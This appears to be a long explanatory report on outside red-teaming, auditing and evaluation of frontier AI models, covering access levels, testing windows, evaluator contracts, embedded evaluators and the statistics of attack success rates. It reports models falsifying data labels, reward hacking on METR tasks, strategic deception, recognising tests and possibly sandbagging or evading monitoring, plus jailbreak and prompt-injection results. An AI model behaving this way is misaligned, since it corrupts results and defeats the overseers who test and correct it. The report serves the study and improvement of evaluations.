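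METR is also finding its ordinary tests harder to rely on. Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. If so, evidence from inside the companies will matter more.

### How an audit goes further

In a red-team exercise, people look for failures in whatever the developer gives them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits that would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. The auditors would need secure access to information the company keeps private, including training processes, records of decisions and interviews with staff.

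OpenAI's decision in June to let its hacking test continue after a security alert illustrates the difference between red-teaming and auditing. A red team attacking the model would not have found this weakness, because it was in how the company handled alerts. An auditor who read the incident records and interviewed the staff might have found it.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole organisation for this reason. They would include deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to state how much confidence a reader should have in the result, using four AI Assurance Levels:

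- AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice, and is their recommended starting point for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 involves more private information, less reliance on the company's own statements and a fuller view of the organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

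Even a good audit today cannot rule out deception by a company determined to mislead its auditors. A red-team result is narrower but depends less on trust, because a working jailbreak proves a weakness whatever the company says.

An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer changes the model or the software around it. Under the proposal, auditors would state the conditions in which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions change. Automated checks would cover the parts that change quickly, and auditors would return after a major release or a serious incident.

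Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise and that there are too few qualified auditors. They recommend accreditation and a body to audit the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo, that might do this work or benefit from it. That is a reason to look closely at how much auditing they recommend, though the case for checking a company's claims doesn't depend on who is making the case.

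At Anthropic's invitation, METR reviewed one chapter of the company's report, on automated research, in November. METR used private evidence to check whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold that the company had set for itself, and it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether they had.

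## How much access and time do outside testers get?

Few outside testers see as much private evidence as METR did at Anthropic. Most get a version of the model, a deadline and a contract that limits what they can publish, and all three affect the value of their findings.

### From the public product to the company's records

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access lets the tester inspect and change them. Access to the model is separate from information about the company's own work, so a tester can have plenty of one and little of the other.

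| Access | What the tester gets | A question the tester can now answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The service that customers use, after release | Can users get harmful help from it today? |
| Early black-box access | The model before release, sometimes without refusals or filters | What could it do if somebody got past its safeguards? |
| Grey-box access | The probabilities behind its answers, a view of some internal activity, and further training on the tester's data | Could retraining bring out a dangerous ability that prompts do not? |
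| White-box access | Full inspection and control of its internal activity | Does it behave worse when the tester suppresses its internal signs of recognising a test? |
| Documents and staff | Internal results, written answers and interviews | Did the company's own tests contradict what it published? |

The probabilities are useful for studying rare failures. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in an answer gives the chance of that exact answer. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, a black-box tester would need about 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once, while a grey-box tester could calculate its probability directly. The calculation covers only one wording, though, and a model can give the same dangerous advice in many ways.

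Anthropic ran the white-box experiment in the table on Claude Opus 4.6. The system card has a section on inhibiting the model's internal representations of being tested. An outsider who can only send prompts cannot repeat that work.

For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Such access is often partial. Anthropic's February 2026 chapter on automated research relied on internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a staff survey. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR through other joint work.

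Deeper access carries risks for the developer. Charnock and colleagues warn that a tester could use the probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and that white-box access might help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having testers work on site. Developers also have some reason to worry about evaluators' security. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

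For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards and the model's raw chain of thought. It also provided instructions for using the Codex harness and answers to a questionnaire about risk. Even with this generous black-box access and some company information, METR did not get a reliable measurement of the model's time horizon. METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours if it counted the model's cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success.

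### Days of access and days of work

Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, in which the Substack writer miclchen collected published testing times and quoted the wording in system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list is a guide and doesn't replace the originals. The weekday counts are calculated from the published periods, and a dash means no published figure is known.

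| Model | Tester | Published period | Weekdays | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | — | Checkpoint from that month |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days of access | 5 | Earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of evaluation | About 15 | First checkpoint received 10 July |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks of evaluation | About 10 | First checkpoint received 4 November |
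| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days of testing | 6 | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | — |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | — | — | Final checkpoint and a version without safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days | 4 | Pre-release version |
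| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | — | — | — |
| Google DeepMind's 2026 models | — | — | — | — |

The Astra figure comes from NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. OpenAI and SecureBio had agreed on five business days, but SecureBio received four, after it had already reduced the scope of its assessment.

The published periods do not all measure the same thing. METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release but evaluated it for three weeks. For Opus 4.5, the American institute had a one-week window that included at least two or three days of red teaming. Reporting only the week could make the testing seem more than twice as long as it was. None of these figures accounts for how many people were working.

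Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. He expects the shortage of time to get worse.

The experts OpenAI invites to its own red-teaming campaigns have sometimes had much longer. OpenAI gave its GPT-4o red teamers various versions of the model starting in early March 2024, about two and a half months before launch. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks on GPT-5, but miclchen points out that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and not an independent third party.

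Short windows are particularly awkward for tests of agents. A typical successful run on UK AISI's hardest hacking range took GPT-6 Astra about 43 hours. A tester with three days who found a mistake in the set-up after such a run would not have time to finish another. Running several copies at once would give more results, but the mistake would affect all of them.

Outsiders who test a single early checkpoint may also get a version that is weak in the area they are testing. During the training of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that some checkpoints did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomy. The company therefore used the highest score from any checkpoint in its assessment of dangerous capabilities, which an outsider with only one checkpoint cannot do.

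### The 20-day standard

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, describes 20 business days as often necessary for "substantially novel systems", which leaves room for a shorter test of a minor update.

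By that measure, UK AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 were 15% of the standard, and SecureBio's four days with Astra were 20%. GPT-5 comes closest, with 20 weekdays from the day METR received its first checkpoint to the day before the release. But it is unclear whether METR kept its access throughout, and its evaluation took only three weeks.

Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems. They can run existing tests and try basic attacks, but they rarely have time to design new methods, adapt the harness to the model or repeat a test that failed. A low score from a short test may therefore reflect poor elicitation.

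Longer windows require more support from the developer's staff and may delay the release. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the results no longer describe the version the public gets. A sensible compromise would be to give testers an early checkpoint for building and debugging their tests, then a few days to repeat the most important ones on the final version.

The Code also calls for "appropriate" access to the model but does not define the term. It allows for best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as black-box, grey-box and white-box access, which give testers progressively more information about the model. They suggest black-box access for minor updates or low-risk models, grey-box for significant jumps in ability, and white-box for step-changes or when the release decision depends on the result.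 If their reading is right, a developer could meet the lowest of the three standards without letting anyone see inside a model.

### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. Anthropic's system card does not give the length of Apollo's access.

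Apollo expected the experiments it needed for Opus 4.6 to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment at that stage. It had faced a related difficulty a few months earlier with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had for less than a week. That model rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo said the model might have recognised them as tests. The experiments Apollo wanted for Opus 4.6 may have been meant to distinguish real honesty from good behaviour under observation.

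Apollo was right to decline if it thought its results would not support a conclusion. A brief all-clear in the system card would have reassured readers more than the evidence justified. But the refusal did not stop the release, and an evaluator that depends on developers for access risks losing it by declining often.

### What evaluators agree to

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI calls them illustrative, so individual agreements may differ.

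Assessors must keep the terms of the agreement, their work for OpenAI and what they learn about the company confidential. Some of the excerpts limit this duty to two years, except for trade secrets. They may use their work in non-commercial research, but must submit it to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing.

The definition of a "non-public model" includes any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. Results from an early checkpoint or a version without safeguards could therefore remain confidential even after OpenAI releases the finished model. These are the versions outsiders most often test before a release.

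OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It writes that "no payment is ever contingent on the results". This removes the most obvious incentive to write a favourable report, but assessors may still hope that one will win them another contract.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but accepts free use of companies' models. According to NPR, METR acknowledges that this free use and its work on non-public models give it a reason to keep relations with the companies "cordial". It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Access is probably harder for METR to replace than money, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

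### Do the terms weaken independence?

The best argument for confidentiality is that companies would share much less without it. Evaluators need details of safeguards and unreleased models, and publishing some of those details would help attackers or competitors. METR thinks it is reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive material. It also supports trying out methods of outside evaluation before anyone builds a formal oversight system.

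OpenAI's reviews of METR's reports seem to have removed little. Lucas Sato of METR listed the material removed from its GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He wrote that the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. METR said the same about its GPT-5.6 Sol report.

But METR and OpenAI had only an informal understanding that the review was about confidentiality, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The warning is fair, because readers see only the reports that OpenAI has approved and can't tell from them whether it blocked others.

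Evaluators have tried to set their own terms. SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety training or filters, and discloses what access and funding it received. Under its principles, developers can identify confidential business information for removal but cannot remove results because they are unfavourable. SecureBio indicates whether any redactions materially affect the conclusions. It also keeps some of its test questions secret to check whether a model has done well only on questions that may have leaked.

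These rules do not guarantee publication. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish the narrow reviews it does for the company, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, so it may be unable to release a report even if it controls the text.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Apollo's refusal and SecureBio's shortened test of Astra both fit that description. The disclosures AEF-1 encourages reveal weak terms but do not give evaluators more time.

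### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged the same. These *embedded evaluators* would have roughly the same access as employees. They could watch training, talk to staff and investigate a strange result without waiting for the next release.

This would help with a problem that METR described in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a future model misbehaved less often, it might be safer, or it might have learned to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. METR thinks that telling which is true requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release doesn't provide.

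Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, with its specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Accenture was already a commercial partner that helps sell Anthropic's tools to other businesses, and the two companies had announced a joint business group in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is also paying for the evaluation directly. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

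The objection is sound. Accenture may do the work honestly, but a damaging report could make it harder for Accenture to sell Anthropic's products. When NPR asked about the conflict, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture referred NPR to press releases that did not mention it.

On 15 October Anthropic announced a more independent arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

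If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can object publicly without revealing the missing material. The six evaluators also work separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose its regulator or ask the examiners to leave.

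METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. SecureBio is in the lowest tier. Even under METR's terms, large parts of an assessment can be kept from the public, as with its heavily redacted November assessment.

OpenAI is not known to have made a similar appointment by December 2026, but it has let outsiders examine some of its internal systems. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March, months before either company made its pledge, so OpenAI might have allowed the October exercise even without its pledge.

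### The White House accord

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. One clause commits the companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord introduces no regulation.

The wording quoted by NPR could describe either METR's six employees at Anthropic or a consultant who spends a week reading documents. Anthropic's agreement with METR is the clearest step since the accord that fits this wording, though it also fulfils the promise Amodei had already made. Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia are not known to have announced anything comparable.

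Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. No such laws existed when NPR reported on the accord. The EU's AI Act recommended that large developers use outside evaluators but did not require it.

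## What does a red-team result measure?

A single working jailbreak proves, without statistics, that a model has a weakness. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that some red teaming aims only at this kind of "existence proof". A search that finds nothing proves much less, because it only puts an upper bound on how often attacks like the ones the testers tried can succeed.

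To calculate the limit, suppose that every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. If 300 attempts all fail, the upper bound on *p* is 3/300, or 1%.

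Medical researchers apply the same rule when nobody in a trial suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no harmful events does not show that a treatment is harmless, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. For a red team, that includes asking whether the judge would have noticed a successful attack.

The bound is too low if the attempts are not independent. Suppose the 300 attempts were 30 tries at each of ten scenarios, and the scenario alone determined whether an attack worked. The testers would have only ten independent observations, and the upper bound would be about 26%.

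Even a correct bound applies only to the conditions of the test. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research had GPT-6 Astra label data for a simulated study of AI welfare. When the prompt explained that inaccurate data would cause harm, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the falsification rate. Without the explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, more than ten times that bound. With only 100 runs, Apollo would probably have missed the problem, because at that rate there is about an 84% chance that none of them would contain falsified labels.

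Real attackers also don't pick their attacks at random from the testers' collection. They drop what fails, build on what nearly works and copy one another. If one attack in 10,000 works, 300 random draws will almost certainly miss it, but once somebody finds it and posts it online, everyone else can start with it. The success rate therefore always depends on the attacks as well as the model, and it can change overnight even if the model doesn't. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks exploited this gap between fixed tests and adaptive attackers, beating defences that had stopped 99% of a fixed set.

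### From one attempt to many

The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is one minus the chance that they all fail:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that fails in 0.21% of attempts on average, as Astra did in OpenAI's internal tests of indirect prompt injection, could have very different patterns of failure. The table shows the share of scenarios that an attacker would break under three of these patterns, for a hypothetical model with that average. In the last two, the model never fails in the remaining scenarios.

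| Attempts per scenario | Every scenario fails 0.21% of the time | 2.1% of scenarios fail 10% of the time | 0.21% of scenarios always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| 15 | 3.1% | 1.7% | 0.21% |
| 100 | 19% | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 2.1% | 0.21% |

These patterns can have the same average, but a patient attacker would break 88% of the scenarios if they all have a small weakness, and 0.21% if only a handful always fail. The developer could fix that handful one by one, whereas a small weakness everywhere calls for a more robust model or a limit on repeated attempts. A useful report would therefore give results for each scenario, or at least for several numbers of attempts.

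Real results tend to fall between the extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Those were tests of ability, but successful attacks also cluster in particular scenarios. In Gray Swan's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, 15 attempts broke fewer scenarios than the formula predicts.

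Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment on Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. They sent it 100 harmful requests, 49 times each under each of 49 settings. Under most settings, about 20% of attempts succeeded. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts differed considerably between settings, because some settings gave many more requests a small chance of success.

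An attack that rarely succeeds can also be cheap to repeat until it works. At 0.21% per attempt, an attacker facing the first pattern needs about 476 attempts on average for one success, which would cost about $48 at 10 cents per attempt. For this reason, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, recommends that reports of repeated attempts consider the expected cost of a success.

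### When are two success rates comparable?

Success rates from different reports are rarely comparable, because the testers may have measured different things. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, which would make the new drug look better even if it did nothing.

In a published comparison of two ways of attacking Llama 2, the newer method scored 89% and the older one 31%. However, the newer method had 392 answers to choose from for each request, and the older one had a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. The comparison therefore does not show that the newer method is better, though it may be.

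Plain repetition can account for much of an attack's apparent strength. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated harmful requests to a small version of Llama 2, without any jailbreak, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once in 50 attempts. The best of 17 jailbreaks in another team's study had scored 88%, though with a different judge. Both results are for an old model, and newer models may resist repetition better, but anyone announcing a new attack should first show that it works better than repeating the plain request.

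The result also depends on the choice of requests. The study of 17 jailbreaks used 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in its political category against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two plainly allowed requests. The study had reported success rates above 80% in that category for two OpenAI models, but those rates are weak evidence about safety if acceptable answers counted as successful attacks.

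Judges make mistakes, and they may make more of them on one model than on another. If α is the true success rate, the rate that testers should expect to report is:

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The reported rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if, for instance, the judge catches 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes on one model, but catches 76% and miscounts 16% on the other. The problem would not be visible from the judge's overall accuracy.

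Counting failures as successes inflates the reported rate most when real successes are rare. If the true rate is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of successes but miscounts 1% of failures, the reported rate will be about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten of the reported successes will be mistakes. OpenAI had a less extreme case with GPT-5.5, which scored 86.8% for safe answers on hateful content, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations.

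Safeguards and test versions can differ even within one table. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* compares Muse Spark with three rival models. Most of Muse Spark's scores come from the bare model, but its refusal scores come from the deployed system, which has additional safeguards. Some of the rivals' hacking scores come from their developers' system cards. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, Muse Spark scored 65.4% on all 40 challenges, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on 37 of them.

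The difference in the Cybench tests doesn't change which model scored higher. Even if Opus 4.6 had failed all three missing challenges, its score would have been about 86%. A check like this is worth doing before dismissing a comparison, but it works only when the report discloses how the tests differed and the scores are far apart.

Comparing scores across one developer's successive system cards is also unreliable. OpenAI advises against direct comparisons with scores from earlier cards because it changes its policies, judges and test questions over time, and often retests the latest versions of its older models. The older models' scores in the newest card are a better basis for judging a trend.

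### Harness and budget

The result of an agent test also depends on the harness and on how much work the agent is allowed to do. Testers usually measure this budget in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI reports that on UK AISI's simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the score there was a lower bound on what the models could do.

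The Decoder reports that UK AISI later found that a larger token budget helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a fixed budget can make progress between generations look slower than it is.

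Some agents fail because the harness does not retain the information they need about their earlier work. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed better in long hacking tests when the harness used *compaction*, which preserves the relevant information as the record of the work grows. Using the same simpler harness for every model would make the comparison consistent but would underestimate GPT-5.5.

The same applies to attacks on safeguards. For its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, UK AISI built a custom harness that made the attack stronger. Testers who only typed prompts might have judged the safeguards adequate. OpenAI points out that testers can also make an attack too strong, by using a far larger budget than the attackers they are worried about would have. That seems less dangerous than making it too weak, provided the report states the budget, because readers can discount an attack that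 needed a budget that large but can't estimate the effect of one that nobody tried.

### Reward hacking and other scoring problems

METR initially estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking. After METR stopped counting those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours, according to OpenAI's guide. The model's behaviour was the same in both calculations, so the change in scoring alone cut the estimate by more than half.

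How METR treated cheating made an even bigger difference to its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the higher figure, over 270 hours, is outside the range METR considers reliable for its test. Counting every cheat as a failure is the more sensible way to measure honest ability, though it may underrate a model that could have solved some of the tasks properly.

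Checking for cheating is slow. METR runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs per model. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before the final scoring. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks, which is longer than some outside testers get with a model before release.

OpenAI's guide also warns that results can be distorted if a model has seen the answers in training, refuses a question it could have answered, or is given a task that nobody can solve. Meta found signs of the first two in its comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to remember winning solutions to some machine-learning competitions, which would inflate their scores. Opus 4.6 also refused so many chemical and biological questions that Meta left its capability scores out of the comparison. Including them would have made refusals look like a lack of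 knowledge.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test can distort the result, according to O'Brien in *Evaluation Awareness*. It can deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities or behave better than usual on a test of its conduct.

Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by giving it reason to believe that high scores might lead its developer to remove an ability or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered at least 99.6% of the questions correctly on each test. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with 0% in the control samples. GPT-5.5 may have no inclination to underperform, or it may have answered correctly because it recognised the test.

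Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed at the time. Meta investigated and found evidence that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to release the model, and they were mainly outside tests with publicly available materials. On Meta's own tests of dangerous capabilities, Muse Spark almost never mentioned being tested. Meta accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that tests of behaviour alone cannot rule this out.

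GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at the high "xhigh" reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. GPT-5.5's rate at xhigh was 27.7%. Apollo had only three days for the work. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

Awareness rates are no easier to compare than attack success rates. GPT-5.5 scored 52% in one set of Apollo's tests and 27.7% in another, and Forkast gives 43% for a checkpoint of the same model. These rates count only the cases where a model says it suspects a test, so Forkast's lower figure of 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol may not be an improvement. A model that stopped mentioning its suspicions would have a lower rate without being any easier to test, and OpenAI has found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol does.

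Evaluators can check this effect by excluding cases in which a model voices suspicion that it is being tested. In OpenAI's simulation of tasks from its own staff, Astra voiced suspicion in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model did so, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Voiced suspicion therefore does not explain Astra's better result, although unvoiced suspicion still could.

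Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, if it does something harmful because it thinks nothing is real. UK AISI could not rule this out for Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks. The problem affects jailbreak tests less. Dangerous instructions are just as dangerous if the model suspects a test when it gives them, although a refusal may be partly due to that suspicion.

Researchers disagree about how much they can still trust the tests. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to draw conclusions beyond the settings tested, but he sees fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of a much longer-term goal. Both views could be right, since the tests could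 provide good evidence about today's models even if they will soon stop working.

### Testing one version and releasing another

A red-team result describes the version of the model that the evaluator tested. No model had solved UK AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, until the institute tried a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, which solved it in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had the same name, so someone who had read only its result would have underestimated the newer one. AISI says that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what the best AI can do.

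Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. The result proves that the newer checkpoint can solve the range, but the numbers alone don't show that every earlier failure was due to a lack of ability.

A red-team result can also overstate the risk of the released model. In May 2025, Apollo Research found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The finding was a useful warning to Anthropic during development, but it did not measure the model that customers later used. Apollo has since tested several near-final checkpoints, which change less before release.

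Two products can also share one model but give it different amounts of computation. OpenAI treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as good proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same model with more computation for each answer, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computation could affect the risk. Relying on the GPT-5.5 results is reasonable for ordinary refusals but riskier for hacking, where UK AISI found that extra computation makes a large difference.

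### What each kind of claim needs

OpenAI's May 2026 guide divides the claims that an evaluation can support into three types, each with its own requirements.

| Claim | How to run the test | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the system can do a certain kind of task | Use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have | The set-up, elicitation methods, effort, time and cost, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for real use |
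| Safeguard strength: the protections withstand a certain kind of attacker | Make the strongest credible attack that such an attacker could mount | The behaviour tested, the exact safeguards, the attack strategy, the harness and the effort |
| Comparison: one system does better than another | Keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses | The shared set-up, cost and known limitations |

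One test can rarely support all three. METR's time horizons suit comparison because METR uses the same tasks and scoring across models, uses a small set of harnesses, and retested models when it changed the system. A harness built for one model would be better for finding that model's limits but would make the comparison less fair.

For a capability claim, a report should also state whether performance was still improving when the testing budget ran out. If it was, the score is a lower bound on the model's capability. For a safeguard claim, the description of the attacker matters most. "No jailbreak found" could mean that experts searched for months or that a program replayed last year's prompts. Only the first would reassure a company worried about skilled criminals.

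OpenAI suggests that an open-source harness, such as its own Codex CLI, could be the common harness for comparing models in coding tests. OpenAI's models may be better adapted to Codex CLI than rival models are, so a fixed set of harnesses from several developers, which OpenAI's guide also allows for, would be fairer.

OpenAI also wants every type of report to explain how the testers looked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance, and how any cases they found affected the score. It leaves open how outsiders should test whether a model is inclined to misbehave. Evaluators have not yet agreed on a standard of evidence for claims of that kind, and a model's awareness that it is being tested makes one harder to set.

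## What do published reports show, and do developers act on the findings?

People outside an AI company often learn about its external testing from a few lines in a system card. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long and states that the company ran most of the evaluations itself. Its passage on attacks by outside testers against the model's cyber safeguards is about half a page long.

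Anthropic hired three firms to attempt a set of hacking tasks that the safeguards were supposed to block. Trajectory Labs completed one of them. 10a Labs completed none, either by hand or with an automated attacker, and Gray Swan's automated attacker also failed at every task.

| Question | What Anthropic reports | What the passage leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested? | Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan, under contract | How many people worked on it |
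| Which version? | An earlier snapshot of Opus 5 | How much earlier, and what changed afterwards |
| How long? | About 100 hours for Trajectory Labs and 16 for 10a Labs | The dates, and any time figure for Gray Swan |
| How many attempts? | 150 per task for Gray Swan | The number of tasks, and the other firms' attempts |
| What failed? | The safeguards on one task | Which task it was |
| What did Anthropic fix? | A general aim to find and patch jailbreaks | Whether it blocked this attack |
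| Who approved the text? | Nothing | Whether the firms checked the summary or could publish their own |

Specialists with about 100 hours could get one forbidden task done, but they found no new method that worked across the set of tasks. The significance of that one success depends on how many tasks were in the set. Anthropic says the successful prompting was specific to its task and does not expect it to transfer readily to others.

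If the attempts were independent, Gray Swan's 150 failures on each task put an upper bound of about 2% on its attacker's chance of success per attempt, by the rule of three. An attacker with a 2% chance would need 50 attempts on average, so the result doesn't rule out success by a patient criminal.

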